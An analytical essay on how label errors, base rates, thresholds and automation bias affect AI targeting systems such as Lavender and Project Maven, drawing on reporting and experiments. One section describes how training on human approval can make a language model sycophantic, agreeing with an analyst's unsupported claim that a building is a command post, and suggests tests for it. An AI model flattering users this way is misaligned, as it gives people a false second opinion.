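If 5 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a model that is actually 95 per cent accurate scores 90.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), and a perfect model scores only 95 per cent.

Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across ten test sets of images, text and audio. The rate ranged from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for a collection of quick drawings, and was 5.8 per cent for ImageNet. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers reviewed each one, or a sample of them in the largest collections. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The figures are minimums because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm hadn't flagged.

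The formula's assumption of unrelated errors is often false. Northcutt and colleagues found that the wrong labels were mostly systematic, meaning that people confused the same things again and again. A model trained on labels with the same confusion will learn it. To allow for this, let q be the share of cases in which the model and the label are both wrong. The formula then becomes:

measured accuracy = a − r + 2q

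If the model's true accuracy (a) is 95 per cent and the share of wrong labels (r) is 5 per cent, the score can be anything from 90 per cent, if the model and the labels are never wrong together, to 100 per cent, if they are always wrong together. They might be wrong together because the labellers called every canvas-covered lorry a launcher and the model learned to do the same. The test would then count as correct a mistake that could kill a lorry driver. To detect this, somebody must relabel part of the test set using better information than the first labellers had.

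Larger models may be more prone to copying labelling errors. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images, larger models did better than smaller ones when scored against the original labels but worse when scored against the corrected ones. The effect was too small to change the overall ranking of models on ImageNet as it stands, but they calculated that if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6 per cent, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

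Labelling errors do much more harm when the target is rare. Of the 1,000 filmed vehicles in the earlier example, 50 are launchers. If labellers get 5 per cent of the vehicles wrong at random, they will on average label 47.5 of the launchers correctly, but they will also label 47.5 of the 950 other vehicles as launchers. Half of the vehicles labelled "launcher" will therefore be something else. A perfect detector tested against these labels would seem to miss half of the launchers, while its measured accuracy would still be 95 per cent.

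Missing labels can change which system looks better. Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on the old and new KITTI labels, using a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects, placing boxes well and avoiding false reports. YOLOv8-L, trained on the old KITTI labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7. Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever objects a user describes in words, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable overall, and they were more stable on the other collections than on KITTI. But someone choosing between these two detectors for KITTI's streets would pick YOLOv8-L based on the old labels and Grounding DINO based on the new ones. The new labels are the better guide if the buyer cares about distant or half-hidden cars, and otherwise the old ones are.

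### When the data grow old

Stadelmann and colleagues write that developers stop changing a model's parameters when training ends, and say they know of no widely used system that keeps learning during use. Somebody therefore has to decide when to collect new data and retrain. An enemy has good reason to make the old data useless, for example by repainting vehicles or building decoys, and the ICRC warns that deliberate deception can do this quickly.

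Some data, such as a record of what a building is used for, go out of date even if the model doesn't change. People can also fail to load current information, an error that retraining an image-recognition model would not fix. According to the ICRC report, before US forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, operators had failed to load a list of protected sites into the attacking aircraft's guidance system. This contributed to the crew misidentifying the hospital as a Taliban compound.

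Corrections from the field can keep a model up to date, but they tend to be one-sided. In the example of 1,000 vehicles, operators who checked every report would find the 20 false positives, and developers could add those pictures to the training set with the right labels. The retrained model should then mistake fewer buses for launchers.

But nobody has checked the ten launchers the software missed. If developers assume every unreported vehicle was harmless, they will add the ten launchers to the training set labelled as ordinary traffic, and the next version may be even worse at finding them. Staff can avoid this by also checking a random sample of what the software did not report, but they would have to look at roughly 470 vehicles to find five of the missed launchers.

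### Learning from human approval

Corrections also depend on people being willing to disagree with the software. Penquitt and colleagues measured this by asking people to classify some objects with a suggested answer and some without. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class's share of the votes was 16.8 percentage points higher when people were shown the suggestion. The effect was 7 points for Pascal VOC and slightly negative for KITTI, so it seems to depend on how hard the objects are to tell apart. A statistical correction reduced the figure for kitchen objects to 7.2 points.

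If developers trained Maven's next version on the labels that its users confirm, the new version would learn some of the current version's mistakes, because users sometimes confirm wrong labels. Developers could measure how often this happens by having a second person label a random sample of cases without seeing the software's label, then comparing the answers.

Language models have a related problem because developers often train them further on human approval after they have learned from a large body of text. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people tend to prefer answers that agree with the questioner, the language model will learn to agree.

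Training can turn people's slight preference for agreeable answers into a strong one in the model. Suppose an analyst asks a model to confirm that a building is a command post when the evidence doesn't show it, and that in similar cases during training, people preferred the answer that agreed with the questioner 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.5. In the standard mathematical version of this training, a penalty of strength β limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. If β is 0.1, this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a model that originally gave each answer half the time would now agree about 98 per cent of the time.

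These numbers are invented, and developers rarely reach the optimum or train on approval alone, so the real effect may be much smaller. Developers can also reward the model for correct answers where somebody knows the truth. They can test for the problem by asking the same question twice, suggesting once that the building is a command post and once that it is a school, and counting how often the answer changes. The error matters for targeting because software that repeats the analyst's mistake looks like a second opinion but adds no independent check.

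Training on ordinary text can also lead a model to answer a familiar question instead of the one it was asked. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a model that was told a surgeon was a boy's father but answered that the surgeon was his mother. It made this mistake because the question resembles a well-known riddle with that answer. An unusual intelligence report that closely resembles many ordinary ones could cause the same kind of mistake.

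### Better labels and rare cases

People can also remove a good deal of this error. When Penquitt and colleagues had images relabelled, annotators went over each one several times to add objects that earlier annotators had missed, and other people then drew and checked the boxes. The share of missed objects fell by half or more in all four collections. Northcutt and colleagues found that test sets curated more carefully by people generally had fewer errors than those collected more automatically.

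Cheaper ways of correcting labels can introduce new errors, however, so somebody should check a sample of the corrections as well. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports this problem in earlier work by some of the same researchers, who rechecked the labelling of pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images and found 384 errors, about one for every four images.

None of these experiments shows how much better a trained military analyst would do at labelling a blurred launcher. Penquitt and colleagues used experts mainly to remove duplicates and check the results. Specialists should help most where the correct label depends on knowledge that ordinary annotators lack, such as what a particular launcher looks like under a tarpaulin. An army could test this by having both groups label the same images of vehicles whose identity it already knows.

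Developers can also collect rare cases deliberately. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a child holding a stick. A random set of 10,000 images would contain about ten, which is too few to learn much from or to test on. Even if a model made no mistakes in 300 such scenes, a tester could only be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on them was below 1 per cent. Collecting 300 by chance would take about 300,000 images. Staging and filming 300 varied scenes would be much quicker, although differences between staged and real scenes may cause their own distribution shift.

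Adding many rare cases to a training set can make a model's scores for those cases too high, and developers need to correct for this. If half of the vehicles in the training set are launchers, a well-calibrated model's scores will reflect that proportion. The scores will be much too high in the field, where only 5 per cent of vehicles are launchers. Developers need to multiply the model's odds by 5/95, which turns a score of 0.5 into a 5 per cent chance of a launcher and a score of 0.9 into about 32 per cent. Any threshold that officers set on the uncorrected scores would let through far more false positives than they expected.

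## Thresholds, target definitions and testing

A trained model produces scores, and officers choose the threshold at which a person or vehicle becomes a target. They also define what counts as a target. Changing the threshold or the definition can multiply the number of wrong names on a target list, even if the model stays the same.

### Rare targets

Suppose an army uses software to score 1,000,000 people, of whom 2 per cent are combatants. The software correctly flags 90 per cent of the 20,000 combatants, or 18,000 people, and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the 980,000 others, or 9,800 people. About 65 per cent of the people on the resulting list are combatants. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the others instead, the list would include 980 of them, and about 95 per cent of the people on it would be combatants.

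More generally, let p be the base rate, s the share of real targets that the software flags, and w the share of everything else that it flags. Then:

share of flagged names that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)w)

When targets are rare, the share of errors in the list depends mostly on how w compares with p. If the two are equal, about half of the list is wrong even if the software finds every real target.

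Accuracy also falls when a military uses the same software in a place with fewer combatants. If only 0.2 per cent of the million people were combatants, the better version would produce 1,800 right names and 998 wrong ones, and the share of right names would drop from 95 per cent to 64 per cent.

In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, describes a related argument for tolerating more error at sea. She has heard people argue that once civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of water, everything left in it is essentially hostile. Suppose, with invented figures, that software flags 90 per cent of hostile vessels and 10 per cent of the rest. If 800 of 1,000 vessels are hostile, it flags 720 of them and 20 others, so 97 per cent of the vessels it flags are hostile. In a busy port with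 20 hostile vessels in 1,000, it flags 18 of them and 98 others, so only 16 per cent of those it flags are hostile. The argument therefore depends on the civilian ships having left, which somebody has to check separately.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering a threshold finds more of the real targets, but the names it adds are usually less likely to be real targets than the names already on the list. Suppose the army in the example of a million people starts with a high threshold and lowers it to get more targets.

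| | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |
| Low threshold | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| Names added by lowering it | 1,000 | 8,820 | 10% |

Two-thirds of the names on the longer list are correct, which an officer in a hurry might tolerate. But about nine in ten of the added names are wrong. An officer who samples the whole list will see only the overall error rate, so somebody needs to sample the added names separately.

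The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If one wrongful attack is as bad as k missed combatants, an army should attack only when the chance that the person is a combatant is above k/(k + 1). An army that sets its threshold at 90 per cent is treating one wrongful attack as no worse than nine missed combatants. If it thinks one wrongful attack is as bad as 99 missed combatants, it needs a threshold of 99 per cent. This calculation leaves out harm to bystanders, and including it would raise the threshold.

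It also assumes that a score of 90 means a 90 per cent chance. According to Military Times, the apparent 90 per cent success rate of the experimental Air Force model mentioned earlier was only the model's own confidence rating. Daniel Simpson, then an Air Force major general, called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had fed it the wrong training data.

### The reported check on Lavender

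+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) gives the most detailed public account of officers setting a threshold for killing people. The investigation, conducted with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, is based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender, the Israeli scoring system described earlier, gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

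About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. From then on, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind a name, at least for junior militants.

Checking a random sample of several hundred names is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. If staff checked 300 names and found 270 right, the true share would probably lie between about 87 and 93 per cent. In a list of 37,000 names, that would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong ones, with 3,700 as the central estimate. Because 3,700 is only about one in 600 of Gaza's population, software that almost never flagged a civilian could still have produced thousands of wrong names.

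A larger sample would not have fixed two other limits. The sample contained only flagged people, so it could not show how many militants Lavender had missed. The error rate it gave also applied only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", under constant pressure from above to produce more. The names added on those days probably included a larger share of misidentified people than the sample did. If nobody repeated the check, the army no longer knew Lavender's error rate.

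It is also unclear how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. Another officer, E., said it stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. That is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war, and with a source who said that the tracking lists grew a few weeks later to include everyone Lavender had marked. The 37,000 figure therefore can't be used as a count of attacks.

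### What counted as a Hamas operative

The 90 per cent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine says they tested for "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere it treats the remaining 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers, so a person could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing.

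Suppose, as an invented example, that a list of 1,000 flagged people contains 700 fighters, 200 police officers and civil defence workers, and 100 people with no link to Hamas. If checkers count anyone who works for Hamas as correct, the list is 90 per cent accurate. If they count only fighters, it is 70 per cent accurate. B. said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the machine then began flagging civil defence staff and police officers, who in his view "don't really endanger soldiers".

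A loose definition does more damage if it enters the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used information from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and included civil defence workers among the examples of operatives. The model would then learn the communication habits of people with civilian jobs and be used to find the same habits in the rest of the population.

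Human Rights Watch (2024) says positive-unlabelled learning leaves a great deal to guesswork when applied to a whole population. Developers using this method have examples of known members of a group and a large population about whom they know little, but no confirmed list of non-members. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that used this method. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology.

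In a simple version of the method, the model can learn how likely a person is to be on the list of known members. Developers then divide that probability by the share of all members whom intelligence already knows, which gives the probability that the person is a member. If a person has a 20 per cent chance of being on the list, and intelligence knows a quarter of the members, the person is 80 per cent likely to be a member. If intelligence knows half of them, the figure is 40 per cent. Developers have to guess this share because it depends on how many members remain undiscovered, which the data do not show.

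The calculation also requires the known members to resemble the unknown ones. B. said that the army wanted Lavender to find junior operatives because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. If so, Lavender's training examples probably underrepresented the junior operatives that officers were using it to find.

Even a correct score measures only how well a person fits an algorithm's criteria for suspicion, which doesn't settle whether that person is a lawful target. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war presume people to be civilians, and that the algorithm's criteria don't come from those laws. An officer who sets the threshold decides how much statistical suspicion outweighs that presumption.

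### Seconds, minutes or hours

According to +972 Magazine's sources, the only human check before the army bombed a junior militant's house was whether the target was a man, since the army believed the armed groups had no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". He also said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, brother or other man. A check for a male voice would miss nearly all of those mistakes.

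B. nevertheless defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Another officer argued that an army at war cannot investigate every junior militant and has to accept a margin of error. B.'s argument is about accuracy, and it is a fair one, since grief and anger could well make people worse at identifying targets. But testing it would require error rates for soldiers choosing the same kind of target without Lavender, and none of the sources gives any.

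The Israeli military rejects the whole account. In a statement published in The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using any AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial about prediction is difficult to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, in which the officer said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, though he also said people made the final decisions. Officers could also skip the independent examination even if directives require it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems.

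Dwoskin (2024) gave a second account in *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people. She found that vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel, which suggests buildings and other sites, took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army cut that to one when the war began. A soldier told her that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

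Reducing the requirement from two sources to one could have let through many more mistakes. Suppose a single source would wrongly confirm one in five of the people whom Lavender had flagged by mistake, and that the sources err independently. Of 3,700 people flagged by mistake, 148 would pass a two-source check and 740 would pass a one-source check. All 3,700 would pass if no source were required. Requiring two sources would also reject more genuine militants, which is presumably why the army, being in a hurry, dropped the rule.

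*What is Human in Judgment?* concludes in a footnote, citing Dwoskin, that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. Her reporting supports the second claim much better than the first. Her figure of three minutes is longer than the 20 seconds reported earlier, but two of her sources describe periods or units with little or no checking. The two investigations largely agree on the role of commanders, since +972 Magazine's sources also describe officers approving an error rate and lowering the threshold.

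The length of the list limited how much time soldiers could spend vetting each name. Dwoskin writes that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If 100 were on duty at a time, they had 2,400 working hours a day. Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 1,850 hours at three minutes each. At five hours each, it would take 185,000 hours, or 77 days of the whole centre's work. Commanders who wanted results within weeks had to either shorten the list by raising the threshold or shorten the checks.

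The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. It did not give error rates comparing the process with and without the tools.

### Counting phones to find empty buildings

The same investigation describes a simpler threshold with a more obvious fault. One soldier's unit had to estimate how many civilians were left around about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a green light appeared and the case could go to a commander, who would decide whether to bomb.

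The soldier objected that the formula ignored phones that were off or had no power, and children who had no phone. Suppose a district has 1,000 residents, half of them children without phones, and half of the adults' phones are dead. The mast detects 250 phones, and the light turns green even though everybody is still at home. Human Rights Watch adds that Israel had cut Gaza's power lines and that the fighting had badly damaged the phone network, so dead phones were not rare.

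Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent would have helped only a little, because the underlying measurement was bad. According to the soldier, the army might once have phoned residents to see if they were home, which was slower but more accurate.

### Choosing the test conditions

A test on one district with working phones and a known number of people at home would have quickly exposed that fault. Whether a test finds a fault depends largely on whether the testers include the conditions that cause it.

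A system can fail because of something as minor as a dead battery, which a test that always starts with a full battery would miss. Manson, interviewed by Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), describes a case from 2001 in which US forces in Afghanistan were calling in a strike when the device holding the target's coordinates ran out of battery. When it came back on, it had reset to its own location, and the missile hit the American operators. Manson says that armed forces too often learn about worst cases in the field.

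She gives a similar example from efforts to put Maven's recognition models on drone boats, where sea spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose track of a vessel. Developers had trained these models on a huge collection of images of Chinese ships. In 2025 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a demonstration in which they recognised Chinese destroyers. A demonstration can show that software sometimes works, but calculating an error rate also requires counting the destroyers it missed and the other ships it mistook for them.

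Enemies also change the conditions. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it suits large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. He would have learned little about its performance at the front from a test on vehicles parked in the open.

In February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sent people to help set up a targeting cell in support of Ukraine. According to Bateman and Manson, Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies for better algorithms. They retrained the models overnight on pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the software then began to find things. This is a good example of human work reducing error quickly,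 although Manson gives no rates from before and after the retraining. A model retrained on one column in one winter might need retraining by summer.

### Maven against human analysts

The best-known recognition scores for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times' account of the data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent.

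These figures describe past performance, since developers have had more than two years to collect data and replace models. Maven has also changed. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. A recognition score from before that change doesn't measure how often the newer steps go wrong.

Even as a record of past performance, the comparison is incomplete. It gives no score for analysts in bad weather, so their advantage there could be larger or smaller than 24 points. It also doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, or include a score for analysts using Maven. If Maven and the analysts made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would be right about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.16), and a team that always knew which one to believe would be more accurate than either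 alone. If Maven failed on every object that the analysts failed on, that team would be right 84 per cent of the time, the same as the analysts alone.

Exercises could supply the missing numbers. Organisers know where every vehicle is, so they have the ground truth that is hard to get in war, and they can run the same scenario with each new version of the software. But the staffing figure from the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, described earlier, does not measure errors, and neither does the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the Corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100.

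### What independent testers add

Even honest developers can mislead themselves when they test their own work. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and tests them all on the same 100 images. Some versions will score higher than others by luck, and the best will score about 87 per cent on average. If the company fields that version and advertises its score, it overstates the accuracy by about seven points. A separate team testing it on images the company has never seen would expect to measure about 80 per cent.

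Independent testers can also settle disputes between suppliers. Manson says companies making drones for the Pentagon preferred their own recognition software to Maven's, although she understands that Maven's drew on far more data. Testing the companies' software and Maven's on the same hidden images, with the same rule for what counts as a hit, would show which was better and in what conditions.

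Deadlines are another reason to separate the builders from the testers. Manson told Hendrix that some members of Maven's early team said it cut corners wherever it could to get algorithms past internal checks and into the field. People under that pressure may be poor judges of whether the software works, even if they are right that it is urgently needed.

Testers need to know the subject as well as the software. An internal Israeli audit described by Dwoskin found that some language tools failed to interpret key Arabic slang. For example, Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and one system could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. Finding that mistake takes somebody who knows the slang, but Unit 8200 had been cutting its Arabic specialists in favour of engineers.

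Some errors are discovered only after a strike, when investigators establish who or what it hit. The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for this work. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that in early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works on reducing civilian harm, by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties went from ten people to one. At the start of the war with Iran, Central Command struck 1,000 targets in a day. One person spending an hour on each would need about six months to review that many. Meanwhile, in March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven an official programme and pushed for every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September.

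## What operators do with a machine's recommendation

A test score measures the performance of the software alone. In use, the error rate also depends on whether people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. People can trust the software too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion), and most critics of military AI worry about automation bias.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as approving a strike on a bus that the software called a launcher. An omission error is failing to act because the software raised no alert, such as when it missed a launcher. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) gives several reasons to expect both. Accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out, computers seem objective,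 and someone who followed the machine can share the blame if the decision turns out badly. But people also tend to trust their own eyes and to prefer methods they know well.

Trained people also follow wrong recommendations from machines. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots in a cockpit simulator an automated checklist that pointed to the wrong action. By the usual account of the study, 75 per cent of them followed it, but 25 per cent of a comparison group made the same mistake, so the automation explains about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

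### When it makes sense to follow the machine

Following a machine is only a bias if the machine doesn't deserve it. Take a yes-or-no question that the machine gets right a share a of the time and the person gets right a share h of the time. Assume that they make their mistakes independently, and that neither is better at spotting a "yes" than a "no". When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and:

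chance that the machine is right = a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

When the machine and the human disagree, the machine is right more than half the time whenever it is the more accurate of the two. Bloomberg's accuracy figures, described earlier, were 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts. If those figures applied to a yes-or-no question, Maven would be right in only 22 per cent of disagreements, and an analyst should usually override it. If a later version were right 97 per cent of the time, it would be right in 86 per cent of disagreements, and an analyst who kept overriding it out of habit would be showing algorithm aversion.

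To show that people relied on the machine too much or too little, an experiment therefore has to establish how accurate the machine and the people each were.

### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

In the largest test with a military theme, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy.

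Participants started with five practice rounds, with no time limit and with feedback after each answer. They got 53 per cent right on average, barely better than chance. They then did ten harder rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see all of the aircraft. After their first answer, most received a recommendation and could change their answer. They were told that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of how the adviser was described.

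People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because random advice contradicts the first answer about half the time, they must have switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

It is hard to say whether that was too often. If an extensively tested AI were right 90 per cent of the time, it would be right in about 89 per cent of its disagreements with people this unskilled, so they should have switched to its answer nearly every time. But the advice was right only half the time, and switching was about as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one. The same behaviour looks like algorithm aversion if we go by what people were told in the survey, and like automation bias if we go by how good the advice was.

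Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how familiarity with AI affects reliance on it. They scored each participant's knowledge and experience of AI, then estimated how often people at each level changed their answer on an AI's advice. The estimates were 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. They explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts have learned its limits.

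The top end of that curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Less switching is also not necessarily better, because people who switch less also accept fewer good corrections. A more useful measure is the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, that share was about half for those with the least AI background and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. If this holds up, knowing about AI helps people judge which advice to take, rather than only making them more reluctant to take any.

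Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with perfect scores. That difference is sensible, since the more skilled people's first answers were more likely to be right.

Describing the AI adviser as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points on average, and nearly all of the increase came from people who already trusted AI more than most. An army that publishes its test results may therefore persuade only the officers who already trust AI.

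### West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn repeated the test in May 2025 at the US Military Academy at West Point, with Laura Resnick Samotin, who works there. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports the results. Of the 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

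The analysis of mistakes covers only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| | Public, 25 or under | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds in which people changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

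The third row understates how often people follow wrong advice, because in roughly half of the rounds it counts, the advice was right. The last row is the better guide. It comes from a statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and AI background. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

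The real gap between the public and the cadets may be wider, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often. If first answers were as accurate as practice answers, the public abandoned about a third of their right answers when given wrong advice, and the cadets about a tenth. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

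The statistical results don't support the idea that AI lessons made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice, though *What is Human in Judgment?* cautiously credits their education. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored 0.41 on the index of AI background against the public's 0.25. But in the statistical model, AI background made no detectable difference to following wrong advice, while being a cadet cut the odds by about 60 per cent. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the model would have missed a relationship that rises and then falls. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways: they were all at one selective American academy, they took the test three years later, and they were much better at recognising the aircraft.

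General trust in AI doesn't explain the difference either. The cadets scored 0.61 on an index of trust and the public 0.59, yet the two groups behaved very differently. Surveys of attitudes therefore need careful interpretation. For example, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studies what shapes US servicemembers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. Its findings are useful but may not predict what servicemembers would do with a particular recommendation.

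The cadets did pay more attention to what the survey told them about the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it said testing was still under way. The public's rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (These rates come from the paper's text. Its tables give overall rates about twice as high, without explaining why, but both versions show the cadets switching a little over half as often as the public.)

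*What is Human in Judgment?* takes the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an army with reliable test reports. But the "extensively tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the other one. Officers who rely on a system because it passed its tests can be misled by any fault in those tests, like the people who believed the inflated success rate of the Air Force targeting model described earlier. Honest testing is therefore more important when officers respond as the cadets did.

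### The 45 per cent figure for aversion

The same paper reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in 45.1 per cent of rounds for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets. It concludes that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, but these figures almost certainly don't measure that.

The analysis seems to cover every easy round with AI advice, including the half or so in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. According to the paper, it covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which gives about 519 rounds. The analysis includes 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, and the analysis includes 1,592.

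This matters because the researchers counted anyone who received correct advice and did not switch to it as averse to the AI. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", received the same answer from the AI, and kept it would count as rejecting the AI.

The totals support this reading. The advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258, and the paper counts 229 of those as aversion. For all 229 to be real rejections of good advice, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in at least 89 per cent of the rounds where the advice was right. The same calculation for the public gives 90 per cent. Error rates that high are implausible, because the task had only two possible answers, so guessing would be wrong about half the time, and the cadets had just scored 77 per cent on it.

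The published tables don't show whether the true rate of aversion is high or low, because they don't separate the rounds in which the AI agreed from those in which it disagreed. They also can't support the claim that people undervalue good advice more than they overvalue bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* concedes a related weakness, that someone who keeps their first answer may be sure of it rather than averse to the AI. The figures for following wrong advice don't have this problem, since they count only people who changed their answer.

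### Shooting or holding fire

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested a more realistic decision in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. In 2024, they had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy play a gunner operating a remote weapon from 500 metres away to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, each showing a stranger holding a weapon, a camera or a phone. The orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of a commercial image-recognition system, and half of these labels were wrong.

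The first 54 trainees saw clear footage. Because the labels made no difference to them, the team darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27, expecting trainees to rely more on the labels when they couldn't see the footage well.

| Share of correct decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No labels | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong labels | 75.9% | 72.2% |

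(The paper attributes these scores to the clips with the camera alone, but they average out to its results for all clips, 77.6 and 69.4 per cent.)

None of these differences was statistically significant. Trainees who watched blurred footage did best with wrong labels, but only by three decisions out of about 108. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that fears and hopes about such labels may both be premature, at least for simple scenes.

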